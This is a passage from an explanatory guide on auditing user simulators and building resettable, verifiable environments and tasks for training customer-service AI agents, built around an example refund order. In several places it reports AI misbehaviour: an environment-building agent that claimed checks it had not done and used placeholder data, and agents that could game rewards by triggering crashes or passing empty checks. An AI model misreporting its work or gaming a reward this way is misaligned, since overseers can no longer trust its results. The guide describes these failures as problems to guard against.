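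The fifth component compares how often the agent succeeds. The researchers sort the tasks into five difficulty levels and calculate the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |p_sim(b) − p_human(b)|,

where n_b is the number of tasks at level b, N is the total, and the p's are the agent's success rates with simulated and human users. For the sixth, Eval, a model fills in the survey that people completed after each conversation. Eval is 100 minus the average difference between the two sets of answers, as a percentage of the scale. The index is the plain average:

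USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6.

Comparing groups of participants with each other gives 92.7, since people differ too. The best simulator scored 76.0. Here are its results with a few others:

| User | D1 style | D2 information | D3 clarification | D4 reaction | 100 × (1 − ECE) | Eval | USI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
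| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8b | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 67.4 | 62.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 91.9 | 72.7 | 60.3 |

A model's general ability was a poor predictor of how well it simulated users. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, below the older and weaker Claude 3 Haiku at 61.8. Training on human messages didn't guarantee a good score either. UserLM-8b, which was trained this way, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent.

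The index's component scores are more useful to a builder than their average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked near the bottom of the index, but the agent's success rates with it were as close to those with real people as the rates for different groups of people were to each other. Someone who only wants to estimate a success rate might reasonably prefer it to DeepSeek-V3.1, though it looks like one of the worst choices for giving an agent practice with realistic customers.

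### Success rates and ratings

When people played the customers, the agent in this study succeeded in 63.6% of conversations. With most general-purpose models as the customers, it succeeded more often, in up to 77.8% of conversations. It succeeded less often than with people when the customer was any of the four models fine-tuned for user simulation or human-like behavior, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to those models' trouble following complicated instructions, not to realism. A success rate close to the human one is therefore weak evidence on its own that a simulator is realistic, because the simulator could be too helpful in some conversations and too confused in others, and the two errors could cancel.

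*MIMESIS* reports an even wider spread for a single agent on τ-bench. The agent succeeded 82.4–84.4% of the time with three leading commercial models as the customer, but only about 48% of the time with two small Qwen3.5 models not trained as simulators. With simulators trained for the role, its success rate was within 10.3 points of the 63.6% the paper reports with human customers.

The human figure of 63.6% is identical to the one from the 451-person study, where the agent was GPT-5.2, but *MIMESIS* names GPT-5.5 as its agent. Two different agents are unlikely to produce exactly the same figure, so *MIMESIS* may have reused the older one. If so, part of the gap of about 20 points could reflect a better agent, and being close to 63.6% would be weak evidence about the trained simulators. The differences between simulators are still informative because they don't depend on the human figure.

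Language models also rate agents too favorably. When GPT-5.1 filled in the survey for the human conversations, it rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-point scale. It also overestimated people's willingness to use the agent again by 0.83 points on a five-point scale. However, it was slightly stricter than people in judging whether the agent had completed the task. A builder who used such ratings as a reward would credit the agent for service that real customers found robotic.

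Describing these differences in the simulator's prompt can make it a worse match for real people overall. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, asking it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration after errors. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and emotional messages became rarer despite the instruction. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. The test covered only one prompt and one model, so other prompts might work better. Still, a builder who changes the prompt should repeat the whole comparison, not just check the behavior the change was meant to fix.

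### Errors that an average hides

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, show that a reasonable average can hide large errors. They ran τ-bench's retail tasks five times each, with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, and chose 18 tasks, three for each number of successes from zero to five. The average success rate with simulated customers was therefore 50%. With participants in the United States as customers, it was 45.2%. But on the tasks where the agent had never succeeded with simulated customers, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On the tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded with only 39.0% of people. The calibration error was 15.1 points.

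How the researchers chose the tasks may explain part of this pattern. When an agent fails a task five times out of five, the cause is partly difficulty and partly bad luck, so its success rate on that task would probably rise in new runs even with the same simulator. Task selection doesn't easily explain the drop from 60% to 39.0%, because 60% is already near the simulator's average of 67.8% over all retail tasks. A builder can avoid the problem by using one set of runs to sort tasks by difficulty and another to measure success.

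The agent's success also depended on who the customer was. Seshadri and colleagues recruited about 40 people for most combinations of age and background, and each person attempted four tasks. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with White participants who spoke mostly Standard American English, and 39.4% with Black participants who spoke mostly African American Vernacular English. The calibration error was 11.7 for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Among participants aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. The gap remained after adjusting for age, education and experience with AI, but race and dialect varied together, so the study can't separate their effects. Differences between young adults in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria were smaller and not statistically significant.

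Adding a nationality to the brief does not reliably reduce calibration error. Giving the simulated customer an Indian name and a home in Mumbai reduced it by 7.9 points for Indian participants, but the equivalent prompt for Kenya increased it by 8.6 points for Kenyan participants.

The failures also had different causes. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the human ones. People more often caused the failure themselves, for instance by misunderstanding the task or carrying out only part of it. Role-play may explain some of this difference, because participants can misread their instructions, while real customers act on their own wishes. But real customers make mistakes too, and an agent trained in simulation gets less practice at catching them.

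### What simulators can still do well

Builders often need to know which of two agents is better, rather than exactly how often each would succeed. A simulator that makes every task somewhat easier can still rank the agents correctly.

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for this use. In 909 conversations, 107 people worked with nine AI assistants on mathematics problems or documents, then rated the assistant. GPT-4o played the same users, and a separately prompted GPT-4o rated the assistants in those simulated conversations. The researchers split each assistant's results by problem difficulty or document type and compared the human ratings with GPT-4o's. When the simulated user had only a simple prompt, the rank correlation, where 1 means identical order, was 0.61 for mathematics and 0.55 for documents. Adding a profile of each person's knowledge,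 preferences or way of communicating raised the correlations to 0.77 and 0.70.

These conversations cost about 10 cents each to simulate, compared with $5.33 to $6.50 each with a real person. Simulation also made it possible to test 18 assistants on the same problems with the same user profiles.

Human results are also an inconsistent ground truth, because two people often get different results on the same task and no simulator can match both. When two people worked on the same document topic with the same assistant, they gave different ratings 78.5% of the time. When two people worked on the same mathematics problem with the same assistant, one reached the right answer and the other didn't 35.3% of the time.

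A builder should still expect weaker results on a new product. Dou and colleagues extracted the profiles from the same human conversations they then tried to reproduce, so the simulator had a good deal of information about each user. The assistants also had no shop database to change. For agents that do change a database, Zhou and colleagues recommend a sensible compromise, which is to use simulators to compare many agents, then have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

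### Testing the audits with planted defects

An audit can fail by giving a bad simulator a good score. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately built bad simulators to test for this. (Hengguang Zhou led this study; Xuhui Zhou led the one with 451 people.) They started with records of real people working with agents on web apps, games, designs and similar projects. A language model wrote a profile of each person, and a simulator used the profile to replay the session with a new agent. They then repeated the replay with the same agent, opening message and files, but with a defect in the simulator's setup. An audit detected the defect if at least one of its scores was reliably lower for the defective replays.

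They tried ten defects. The examples below are invented for order 481:

| Defect | What it would look like with order 481 |
|---|---|
| Favoritism towards one agent | Forgives one agent's muddled refund offer and complains about the same offer from another |
| Old dissatisfaction in the profile | Keeps demanding corrections after a correct refund, because an earlier agent did badly |
| Approval of broken work | Thanks the agent for a refund to the wrong card |
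| Premature stop | Leaves before agreeing to the refund |
| Front-loading | Gives the order number, payment method and acceptable refund in the first messages |
| Changed goal | Tries to exchange the belt instead of the jacket |
| Missing constraints | Accepts store credit |
| Changed persona | Writes long, formal paragraphs |
| Doing the agent's work | Tells the agent which tool to call |
| Language switch | Changes to Chinese after the first message |

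The researchers tested how many defects the metrics from four existing audits could detect. The metrics from SimulatorArena and those from SWE-Together, a benchmark based on coding sessions, each detected six. Those from VISTA, a simulation toolkit, detected five, and the behavioral index from the 451-person study detected none. That last result applies only to the study's behavior scores, which compare averages over many conversations. A comparison of success rates might still have detected the defects.

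None of the four audits detected favoritism, probably because a biased customer can seem normal in any one conversation, staying polite, on topic and faithful to the brief. The bias only becomes visible when the same customer deals with several agents. This bias matters most when the simulated user's feedback determines the score, but even a database check would be affected if the customer gave one agent more help.

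Some scores favored the defective simulator. When the simulated users in every replay of a set approved broken work, VISTA's best metric scored the normal set higher only about 1% of the time. The researchers' own comparison of average behavior had a similar problem with conversations that ended too early, because their normal simulator wrote more messages than real users did. Cutting its conversations short brought the averages closer to those of real users.

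An audit has to catch cases where a simulated user praises incomplete work. In a real example from an undamaged simulator, the simulated user asked for a logo and banner for a video channel. One agent delivered image files and another delivered only text prompts for making them elsewhere, but the simulated user called both results "perfect".

### Three levels of checking

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues propose a three-level audit. The first level checks whether agents rank in the same order when scored by simulated users' reactions as when scored by real users' reactions. The second compares the average behavior of simulated and real users, including the types of message they send, how they respond to errors and the share of information that comes from them. The third checks whether each simulated user keeps the original person's goal, requirements and manner.

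This audit detected all ten defects, but the researchers had chosen both the defects and the measurements. It was also far better at judging a simulator over many sessions than at picking out individual bad conversations. With a threshold that let through 5% of the defective replays, its best score kept only 10% of the normal ones, so filtering training conversations this strictly would throw away most of the good data.

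They then used the audit on six undamaged simulators, replaying 351 real sessions:

| Simulator | Ranking agents | Average behavior | Individual users | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile-based, Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| SimulatorArena, GPT-5-mini | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| Profile-based, GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| Profile-based, Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-bench, GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
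| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

The overall score is the geometric mean of the three levels' scores, so one low score pulls it down more than it would an ordinary average. No simulator was best on all three levels. SimulatorArena's simulator ranked the nine agents most accurately, with a Kendall correlation of 0.67, which means it ordered 30 of the 36 pairs of agents correctly if there were no ties. The Sonnet 5 simulator came closer to real users' average behavior, but on the same assumption it ordered only 26 pairs correctly.

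The ranking score relies on a language model's labels for the reactions of both real and simulated users. It also counts the end of a session as a sign of satisfaction, even though some people stop because they have given up. These scores measure how well a simulator stands in for people, not whether it trains good agents.

### An audit before training

A builder can combine these methods to check a new simulator as follows. The session counts are suggestions for a first audit, not established standards.

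| Comparison | Human sessions | Failures it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| About 50 simulated conversations with their briefs | None | Changed goals, dropped limits, leaked facts, early endings |
| Simulated and human messages on the same tasks | 150 | Front-loading, excessive politeness, doing the agent's work, missing frustration |
| Agent success on easy, medium and hard tasks | The same 150 | Customers who are too easy or too difficult, and errors that cancel in the average |
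| The ranking of three agents, by success and by user ratings | 100 more | Favoritism, approval of bad work |
| Results for each important group of customers | About 160 per group | People whom the simulator represents badly |
| The normal simulator with deliberately damaged versions | None | Blind spots in the audit |

**Reading the simulated conversations should come first**, because it costs little and finds the faults that do the most damage to training. If the customer with order 481 mentions the refund too early or accepts store credit, the builder should fix that before paying anyone. When a brief comes from a real conversation, it also helps to check who introduced each requirement. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues describe a case in which the original agent had suggested two pieces of software, but the profile recorded them as the user's own requirements.

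**The next step is to have three people attempt each of 50 tasks**, which gives 150 sessions. With a success rate around 64%, the margin of error is roughly 8 percentage points. That is small enough to detect a gap like the one between 63.6% and 77.8%, but not a gap of 5 points. Dividing the sessions into five difficulty levels would widen the margin to about 17 points per level, so three levels are more practical. These margins assume independent sessions and will be somewhat wider if the same people do several tasks. The simulator should attempt each task many more times, since those runs are cheap.

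To measure how much people differ from each other, the builder can split the participants into two groups and calculate the same scores between them. The simulator should differ from people about as much as the two groups differ from each other. This comparison is especially important for the calibration error, which adds up gaps in both directions instead of letting them cancel, and so stays above zero in a small sample even if the simulator is perfect.

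It helps to add two more agents, one of them clearly weaker, with 50 human sessions each. With so few sessions, a difference between two agents has to be nearly 20 points before it is clear, so this test can show whether the simulator can be used to identify an obviously bad agent, but not which of two similar agents is better.

Deliberately damaging the simulator tests whether the audit can detect faults. For order 481, one damaged version could reveal the acceptable refund immediately, another could approve a refund to the wrong card, and a third could favor one agent. Each version should make at least one measurement worse. If any version doesn't, the audit needs another measurement before anyone relies on its result.

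Without the comparisons between customer groups, this comes to 250 human sessions. Seshadri and colleagues planned for nine or ten minutes per task, and at that rate the sessions would take about 40 hours. Paying people the $20 an hour that Dou and colleagues paid would cost about $800. If the builder uses some of these sessions to improve the simulator, the final check needs new people and tasks.

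The results are also specific to the agent used. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the GPT-5.2 agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-3.5 Turbo's calibration error as the simulated customer fell from 0.339 to 0.105, though the human sessions used for comparison were still those with the GPT-5.2 agent. An agent can also change substantially during training, so it makes sense to repeat a smaller human comparison partway through.

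## Building environments and tasks that can be reset and checked

Even when the simulated customer passes every audit, an agent can get a zero for good work because the shop's software is faulty. The refund tool might crash, or the database might list a jacket in size M that the task assumes is missing. Developers therefore need software that starts in a known state, changes only in predictable ways, and leaves evidence that a program can check. They can adapt existing software, have a model write new software, or have a model imitate the software's replies.

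### What an environment contains

*Davinci-Tool* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a resettable environment as five parts, W = (S, T, ρ, P, E). S is the set of possible states, T is the set of tools, and ρ restores a saved state. P contains the transition rules, which turn a tool call into a new state and a reply. E is the evidence of what an attempt achieved.

For order 481, the starting state fits in four small tables:

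| Table | Rows at the start |
|---|---|
| Orders | 481: delivered, paid with gift card |
| Order items | Jacket, size L: $80, delivered. Belt: $20, delivered |
| Payment methods | Gift card: balance $0. Credit card: on file, not used for this order |
| Stock | Jacket, size M: 0. Jacket, size L: 6. Belt: 14 |

The credit card is there because an agent can't learn to choose the right payment method if there is no wrong one. Five tools are enough:

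| Tool | Arguments | Transition rule |
|---|---|---|
| get_order | order number | Returns the order, its items and the payment method; changes nothing |
| get_stock | product, size | Returns the count; changes nothing |
| exchange_item | order number, item, new size | Reserves the new size if there is stock; otherwise returns an error |
| refund_items | order number, items, payment method | Marks the items as refunded and credits their price; returns an error if an item already has a refund |
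| transfer_to_human | summary | Ends the attempt |

The builder also has to decide which service rules the code should enforce. If refund_items rejected every payment method except the gift card, the agent could find the right one by trial and error without following the rule. In this version the tool accepts either card, and the verifier catches a refund to the wrong one. The tool can't enforce the consent rule because it doesn't have access to the conversation, so the verifier has to check the messages and the order of events as well as the final tables.

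A reset must restore everything that affects the outcome. If the shop accepts returns for 30 days, order 481 will stop being refundable a month after the builder writes it, unless the environment has its own clock. Some differences between attempts don't matter, so Yuan and colleagues remove timestamps and temporary identifiers before they compare final states. Otherwise, two correct refunds would look different.

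### Adapting existing software

Real software already has forms, error messages and quirks, so the builder's main job is to make it start and restart reliably. *Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026) used AI agents to do this for 200 applications on Linux, Windows and Android. Each environment has a configuration file and three setup scripts. The first script installs the software, the second loads realistic data and settings, and the third prepares the starting state for a particular task. For a shop, the scripts would install an online-store package, load a catalogue and add order 481. All tasks for the same application share the first two scripts, and the library saves the result of each stage, so a new task needs only the third script.

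A creation agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, writes the scripts, finds real data, launches the application and takes screenshots. On its own, it often stopped early, used placeholder data, left the software on the wrong screen or reported checks it hadn't done. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore added a separate audit agent, which compares the screenshots and logs with a checklist and sends back a list of faults. The creation agent also records what it learns, which speeds up work on later applications.

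This approach only works for software that developers can run in isolation. Aggarwal and colleagues catalogued about 16,600 applications, but only about 3,400 were free, could run without an online account and needed no special hardware. Setting up one application by hand can take an expert weeks. AI agents do much of that work, but running the applications still takes a lot of computing power because every copy is a complete application. Running more than 400 copies in parallel used 1,600 processors, or about four per copy.

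Once the software runs, it needs tasks. A model that invents a request can easily ask for something the software doesn't allow. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by finding a reachable outcome before they write the request:

1. An exploring agent starts from a saved state and tries the tools, with priority for those it has used least. In the shop, it might look up order 481 and refund the jacket to the gift card.
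2. The software records what changed, in this case the jacket's status and an $80 credit. It discards explorations that fail or leave no usable evidence.
3. A language model writes a request for this outcome without revealing the steps.
4. The environment returns to the saved state, and an agent carries out the request with the help of private notes from the exploration.
5. The new attempt becomes a training example if it reaches the same final state and passes further checks on its tool calls and answer. The example leaves out the private notes.

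This method produced 13,824 demonstrations in eight families of existing environments, including office, web and banking tasks. Every accepted request is achievable but not necessarily allowed. An explorer could refund the jacket to the credit card against the service rules, for example, so the builder has to check those rules separately. The method is also less suited to tasks where the agent should refuse, because a correct refusal changes nothing in the environment for the explorer to discover. Each request also contains all the facts the agent needs, so the builder of a conversational agent still has to move some of them into a brief for the simulated user.

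### Having a model write the environment

If no suitable software exists, a language model can write it. *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline called Agent World Model that does this on a large scale. The pipeline starts with a one-line scenario, such as an online shop, and writes ten tasks that users might want done. It then designs the database tables those tasks need, fills them with records, defines the tools, writes the code and writes a check for each task. After each coding step, it runs the result and returns any error message to the model, up to five times.

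The pipeline produced 1,000 environments, averaging 35 tools and almost 2,000 lines of code each. Generation with GPT-5 cost $57.09 per 100 samples. That is less than a dollar per environment, even if each of the ten tasks needs its own check, and little compared with the cost of verifying that the code is correct.

An environment's code can run without errors and still be wrong. When Wang and colleagues had two language models inspect 100 of the environments, the models found bugs in 74% and 83% of them. Many bugs affected only unusual inputs, but bugs blocked 14.0% and 11.5% of tasks. The models also inspected EnvScaler, an earlier system by Xiaoshuai Song and colleagues that generated 191 environments from existing collections of tasks, and judged about half of its tasks to be blocked (57.1% and 46.8%). Even the lower figures are high enough to matter, although all of them are models'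 opinions collected by the makers of a competing system.

Blocked tasks can also be mistaken for difficult ones. During training, each model failed every attempt at between 24% and 28% of Agent World Model's training tasks. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the tasks are challenging. Some surely are, but if more than a tenth of tasks are blocked, a good part of the unsolved ones may be impossible.

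*EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts more effort into testing. A search agent first looks for the documentation of real services, so that the tools resemble existing ones. A code agent then writes the database and the tools, and a test agent checks that the tools match their descriptions, run, return the expected results and change the database correctly. If a test fails, the test agent reports where the fault probably lies, and the code agent tries again. The check on database changes should catch, for example, a refund tool that marks the jacket as refunded but never credits the card, which a test that only looked for crashes would miss.

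This produced only 85 environments, yet a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters trained on them averaged 33.4 across four benchmarks. The same base model scored 32.7 after EnvScaler's training, 28.7 after Agent World Model's and 29.2 without any of this training. The training methods also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of environment quality, but it does show that the number of environments is a poor guide to their value.

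The number of environments still matters within a single system. Wang and colleagues found that training a small model on 10 environments made it much worse, while training on 100 improved it greatly and training on 526 improved it further. Xu and colleagues found that going from 50 environments to 75 helped more than going from 75 to 85.

Generated tools may work perfectly and still differ from the tools that real services offer. Dong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSpace*, therefore start from more than 200,000 recorded trajectories, with a preference for those that used real services. Fixed rules link two consecutive calls if the second uses a value from the first one's reply, if both concern an object that the first call changed, or if the second succeeds with a different tool after the first returned an error. The weight of a link is

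w(i, j) = N_ij / N_i,

where N_i is how often call i occurs and N_ij is how often call j comes directly after it. If an order lookup appears 1,000 times and a refund follows it 300 times, the link has a weight of 0.3.

Dong and colleagues grouped closely linked tools into 804 environments, only 181 of which contain a tool that can change anything. They generated databases for those 181 and relied on recorded results for the rest. This saves a lot of work, but a recorded result applies only to the call that produced it, so an agent that searches with different words may get no useful answer.

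Yuan and colleagues also use generated environments. They adapted these from EnvScaler's 191 environments and audited them before writing tasks. One program calls every tool, another checks the replies and state changes against the environment's specification, and inconsistencies lead to revisions. They then join two to four environments into larger ones with shared records, making 246 combinations. For instance, a task combining the shop with a courier's system could require the agent to find a parcel number in one before arranging a return in the other.

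Their results suggest that adapted and generated environments complement each other. A 30-billion-parameter model trained only on demonstrations from existing software scored 78.9 on τ²-bench and 28.1 on MCP-Atlas, a test with many real tools. It scored 83.4 and 47.2 when trained only on demonstrations from the combined environments, and 85.1 and 52.8 when trained on all sources together. The full mixture also contained the most data, which may explain part of its lead.

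### Letting a model imitate the environment

A language model can also simulate the shop's software. In Simia, which Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) present in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, a model receives the tool descriptions, the expected reply format, an example trajectory and the conversation so far, and generates a plausible reply to the agent's latest tool call. There is no database, so when the agent looks up a customer, the model makes up an email address, a date of birth and a payment method.

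This makes data easy to produce. For supervised fine-tuning, Simia writes whole trajectories at once, including the user's messages, the agent's calls and the replies to those calls. Li and colleagues turned fewer than 6,000 example trajectories into about 135,000. For reinforcement learning, the model generates the reply to each call as the agent makes it, then labels the agent's attempt a success or failure.

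In one comparison on office tasks, training with imitated replies worked better than using the real environment. A model with 7 billion parameters reached 64.7% on tasks with two applications and 34.5% on tasks with three, compared with 60.8% and 28.6% after training in the real environment. Li and colleagues suggest that the imitated error messages were more helpful. For example, the real software reported only a failure, while the imitated message identified the overlap between a meeting and a lunch break. Builders could also write more helpful error messages into an ordinary environment, as long as the deployed tools will give them too.

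Wang and colleagues got less favorable results when GPT-5 simulated their coded environments, with the same tasks and tools. Their 8-billion-parameter model scored 52.5 on a function-calling benchmark after training in the simulated environments and 65.9 after training in the coded ones. On τ²-bench the gap was small, with scores of 31.3 and 33.5. Simulation also requires a language model call for every step, which makes long training runs slow and expensive.

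The lack of a real state is a serious drawback for order 481. The model might list a gift card as the payment method and, six messages later, confirm a refund to "the original credit card". No table records which is right, and the reward is a model's score of the transcript, which isn't verifiable. Imitation is better suited to trying out an idea for a tool, or to tools such as web search, where small inconsistencies matter less.

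| | Adapted software | Generated code | Imitated replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 200 applications and over 10,000 tasks (Aggarwal and colleagues) | 85 environments (Xu and colleagues) to 1,000 (Wang and colleagues) | About 135,000 trajectories without building an environment (Li and colleagues) |
| Main cost | Setup, and processors for each copy | Testing; generation can cost under $1 per environment | A model call for each reply during reinforcement learning |
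| Typical faults | Placeholder data, wrong starting screen, steps the agent claimed but skipped | Blocked tasks, crashes on unusual inputs, unrealistic tools | Invented or contradictory facts, no final state to check |

A company that wants an agent for its own shop should start with a test copy of its real system if it has one. Otherwise, generated code is the sensible choice for the order 481 example, because a person can read its four tables and five tools in an afternoon.

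### Writing tasks together with their checks

A task needs a starting state, a request and a check, and these can contradict each other when separate steps create them. Suppose a model writes the story of the out-of-stock jacket while another step fills the stock table with random numbers. If the table lists three jackets in size M, a good agent will make the exchange and fail the check, which expects a refund. Yuan and colleagues avoid this in their generated environments by creating the state first and deriving both the request and the check from it.

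Dong and colleagues derive each task and its checks from a sequence of tool calls that has already worked. Their software follows the links between tools at random, runs each call, and backs up to try another when one fails. From the finished sequence, a language model writes a request that doesn't name any tools, as well as checks on the final state, important intermediate states and the results. They keep the task only if the sequence passes every check when the software replays it from the start.

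A successful replay proves that the task has a solution that the check accepts, but not that the request describes that solution. If the sequence refunded both the jacket and the belt but the request mentions only the jacket, the replay will still pass, and every agent that follows the request will fail. A simple remedy is to give the request to a strong model or a person who hasn't seen the solution, then compare their actions with it.

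**The check should also fail before the agent has done anything.** Yuan and colleagues run it on the starting state of tasks that require a change, and rewrite the task if the goal is already met. Otherwise an agent could get full marks without doing the task. Tasks where the agent should refuse are an exception, because the right final state is the same as the initial one. Checking these tasks requires additional evidence, such as a record that the agent looked up the order and explained the rule.

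The builder also has to decide which facts the customer can supply. Xu and colleagues use a model to divide the tools' arguments into external ones, which a user would naturally know, and internal ones, which must come from an earlier tool call. An order number is external, while the database's identifier for the jacket is internal. If no tool returns that identifier, the task is impossible, because the customer can't supply it either.

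Near-duplicates waste training and can make a collection look more varied than it is. Wang and colleagues score how similar in meaning each new scenario description is to the existing ones, and reject it if any score exceeds 0.85. They also cap the number of scenarios in common categories such as online shopping. This keeps out a second version of the same shop, but tasks within a shop must be compared separately. Changing the jacket to a coat, for example, leaves the solution the same. A more useful variation would put size M back in stock, have the order still in transit, or make the belt the item that doesn't fit.

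### Matching difficulty to the agent

An agent learns little from tasks it always or never solves. If all eight attempts in a GRPO group score 1, or all score 0, none differs from the group's average, so the model learns nothing from them.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, make this more precise. Let p be the agent's success rate on a task, and let the update depend on the reward minus p. A success, which happens with probability p, gives a difference of 1 − p. A failure, with probability 1 − p, gives −p. The average squared difference is therefore

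p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

Under some assumptions about the model's gradients, the strength of the learning signal is proportional to this number. It is zero at both extremes and highest at p = 0.5.

| Success rate | p(1 − p) | Chance that 8 attempts include both successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0% or 100% | 0 | 0% |
| 1% or 99% | 0.010 | 8% |
| 5% or 95% | 0.048 | 34% |
| 10% or 90% | 0.090 | 57% |
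| 25% or 75% | 0.188 | 90% |
| 50% | 0.250 | 99% |

The last column is the better guide for standard GRPO, which also divides the differences by the group's standard deviation. This gives every mixed group the same average squared difference, so a 25% task is almost as useful as a 50% one.

Guo and colleagues use the formula to train a second model that writes tasks for the agent. (They call this model an environment simulator, but it doesn't imitate tool replies as Simia does.) It gets the reward

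R = exp(−β(p̂ − 0.5)²),

where p̂ is the agent's measured success rate on a batch of tasks and β sets how quickly the reward falls as p̂ moves away from 0.5. As the agent improves, the model has to write harder tasks to keep its reward. During training, the agent's success rate on the generated tasks rose from 13.8% to between 40% and 60% and mostly stayed there. The agent scored 12.3% higher than one trained with a task writer that wasn't rewarded for difficulty.

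An agent might also succeed half the time on a task with an ambiguous request by guessing what the writer meant, and this reward can't distinguish such a task from one of ideal difficulty. Guo and colleagues tested mostly short tasks and split some longer ones into single steps, so their results may not carry over to long customer conversations.

Dong and colleagues chose harder tasks for reinforcement learning by having the agent attempt each candidate 16 times and keeping only the 653 with one or two successes. Such tasks stay useful for longer as the agent improves, whereas a task it already solves half the time may soon become too easy. However, verifier errors do the most damage when successes are rare. If the agent passes once in 16 attempts, that pass might be a false positive, and training would then reinforce the wrong behavior. The successful attempts are therefore worth reading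 before accepting these tasks.

In the order 481 task, the builder can adjust the difficulty without changing the required final state. If the agent always succeeds, the builder can give the customer two recent orders and have them forget which one contains the jacket. If the agent always fails, the builder can have the customer give the order number in the first message. If the agent still fails, the builder should suspect that the task itself is faulty.

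### Running many copies at once

Reinforcement learning needs many separate copies of each environment. Wang and colleagues run 1,024 copies at a time, for 64 tasks with 16 attempts each. Every copy has its own server and database file, so a refund in one attempt can't affect another attempt. A background process prepares the next batch of copies while the model trains on the current one.

Standard software can handle much of this. OpenEnv, an open-source project from Meta and Hugging Face, puts each environment in a container and gives it the reset and step commands used in OpenAI Gym. NVIDIA's NeMo Gym separates environments and their verifiers from the training code, so developers can change either without rewriting the other.

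With so many copies, some attempts will fail because a server times out or a container doesn't start. Suppose seven of eight attempts succeed and the eighth loses its connection just before the refund. If the interrupted attempt scores 0, the group's average score is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. GRPO then gives that attempt an advantage of about −2.6, which discourages everything the agent did in it. Developers should discard such an attempt or run it again.

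Wang and colleagues instead give environment errors a reward of 0. They report an error rate of about 4%, and specific agent actions caused most of these errors. This is a reason not to discard every crash. If failures lower the agent's score but crashes don't count, an agent can avoid a lower score by triggering a crash. The safest policy is to discard errors that the agent couldn't have caused, and to repair any tool that crashes on strange input so it returns an ordinary error message.

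### An acceptance checklist

Li and colleagues' survey of environment engineering lists four qualities to evaluate: correctness, diversity, complexity and fidelity to the real world. Methods for checking correctness are well established, but those for the other three are less developed, so people still have to judge some of the items below. The numbers are suggestions for a first version.

| Test | Accept the environment or task if |
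|---|---|
| Reset after 20 random tool calls | The tables, clock and files match the saved state |
| Run two copies at once | A refund in one leaves the other unchanged |
| Call each tool with valid input | Only the expected rows change |
| Call each tool with missing, wrong and repeated input | It returns a clear error and doesn't crash |
| Replay a known solution 10 times | It passes every time |
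| End the attempt immediately | The check fails, or asks for further evidence if no change is the right result |
| Refund the whole order, or use the wrong card | The check fails |
| Trace every argument in the solution | It comes from the customer or an earlier tool reply |
| Look for the user brief and the required final state | The agent can't read either |
| Have someone solve the task from the request and brief alone | They reach the required final state |
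| Compare with existing tasks | The solution differs in more than names and amounts |
| Run 16 attempts with the current agent | Some succeed and some fail; a person has read at least one success |
| Count failures by cause | Fewer than 1% come from the infrastructure, and the log separates them from the agent's own failures |
| Show 10 tasks to someone who knows the real shop | They recognize the requests, tools and error messages |

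If all 16 attempts fail, a stronger model or a person should try the task before the builder discards it. If either succeeds, the task is worth saving for later in training, when the agent has improved.

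## Scoring an attempt by its final state

Once an environment passes these tests, the verifier has to turn the recorded results into a reward. For a service task, it can compare the whole database with an expected one, test a list of separate conditions, or check what the agent told the customer. Each method accepts some wrong attempts and rejects some right ones, so the agent also learns from incorrect rewards.

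### Comparing whole databases

Each τ-bench task comes with a reference solution, a list of the tool calls that produce the correct result. The verifier makes these calls in a fresh copy of the database and compares the result with the database the agent left behind. To do this quickly, it computes a hash of each, a short fingerprint that changes if any record changes. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, combine this comparison with a check on the agent's messages:

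r = r_database × r_output.

The first factor is 1 if the databases match, and the second is 1 if the agent told the customer everything the task requires. Each is otherwise 0, so an attempt must pass both checks to score above 0.

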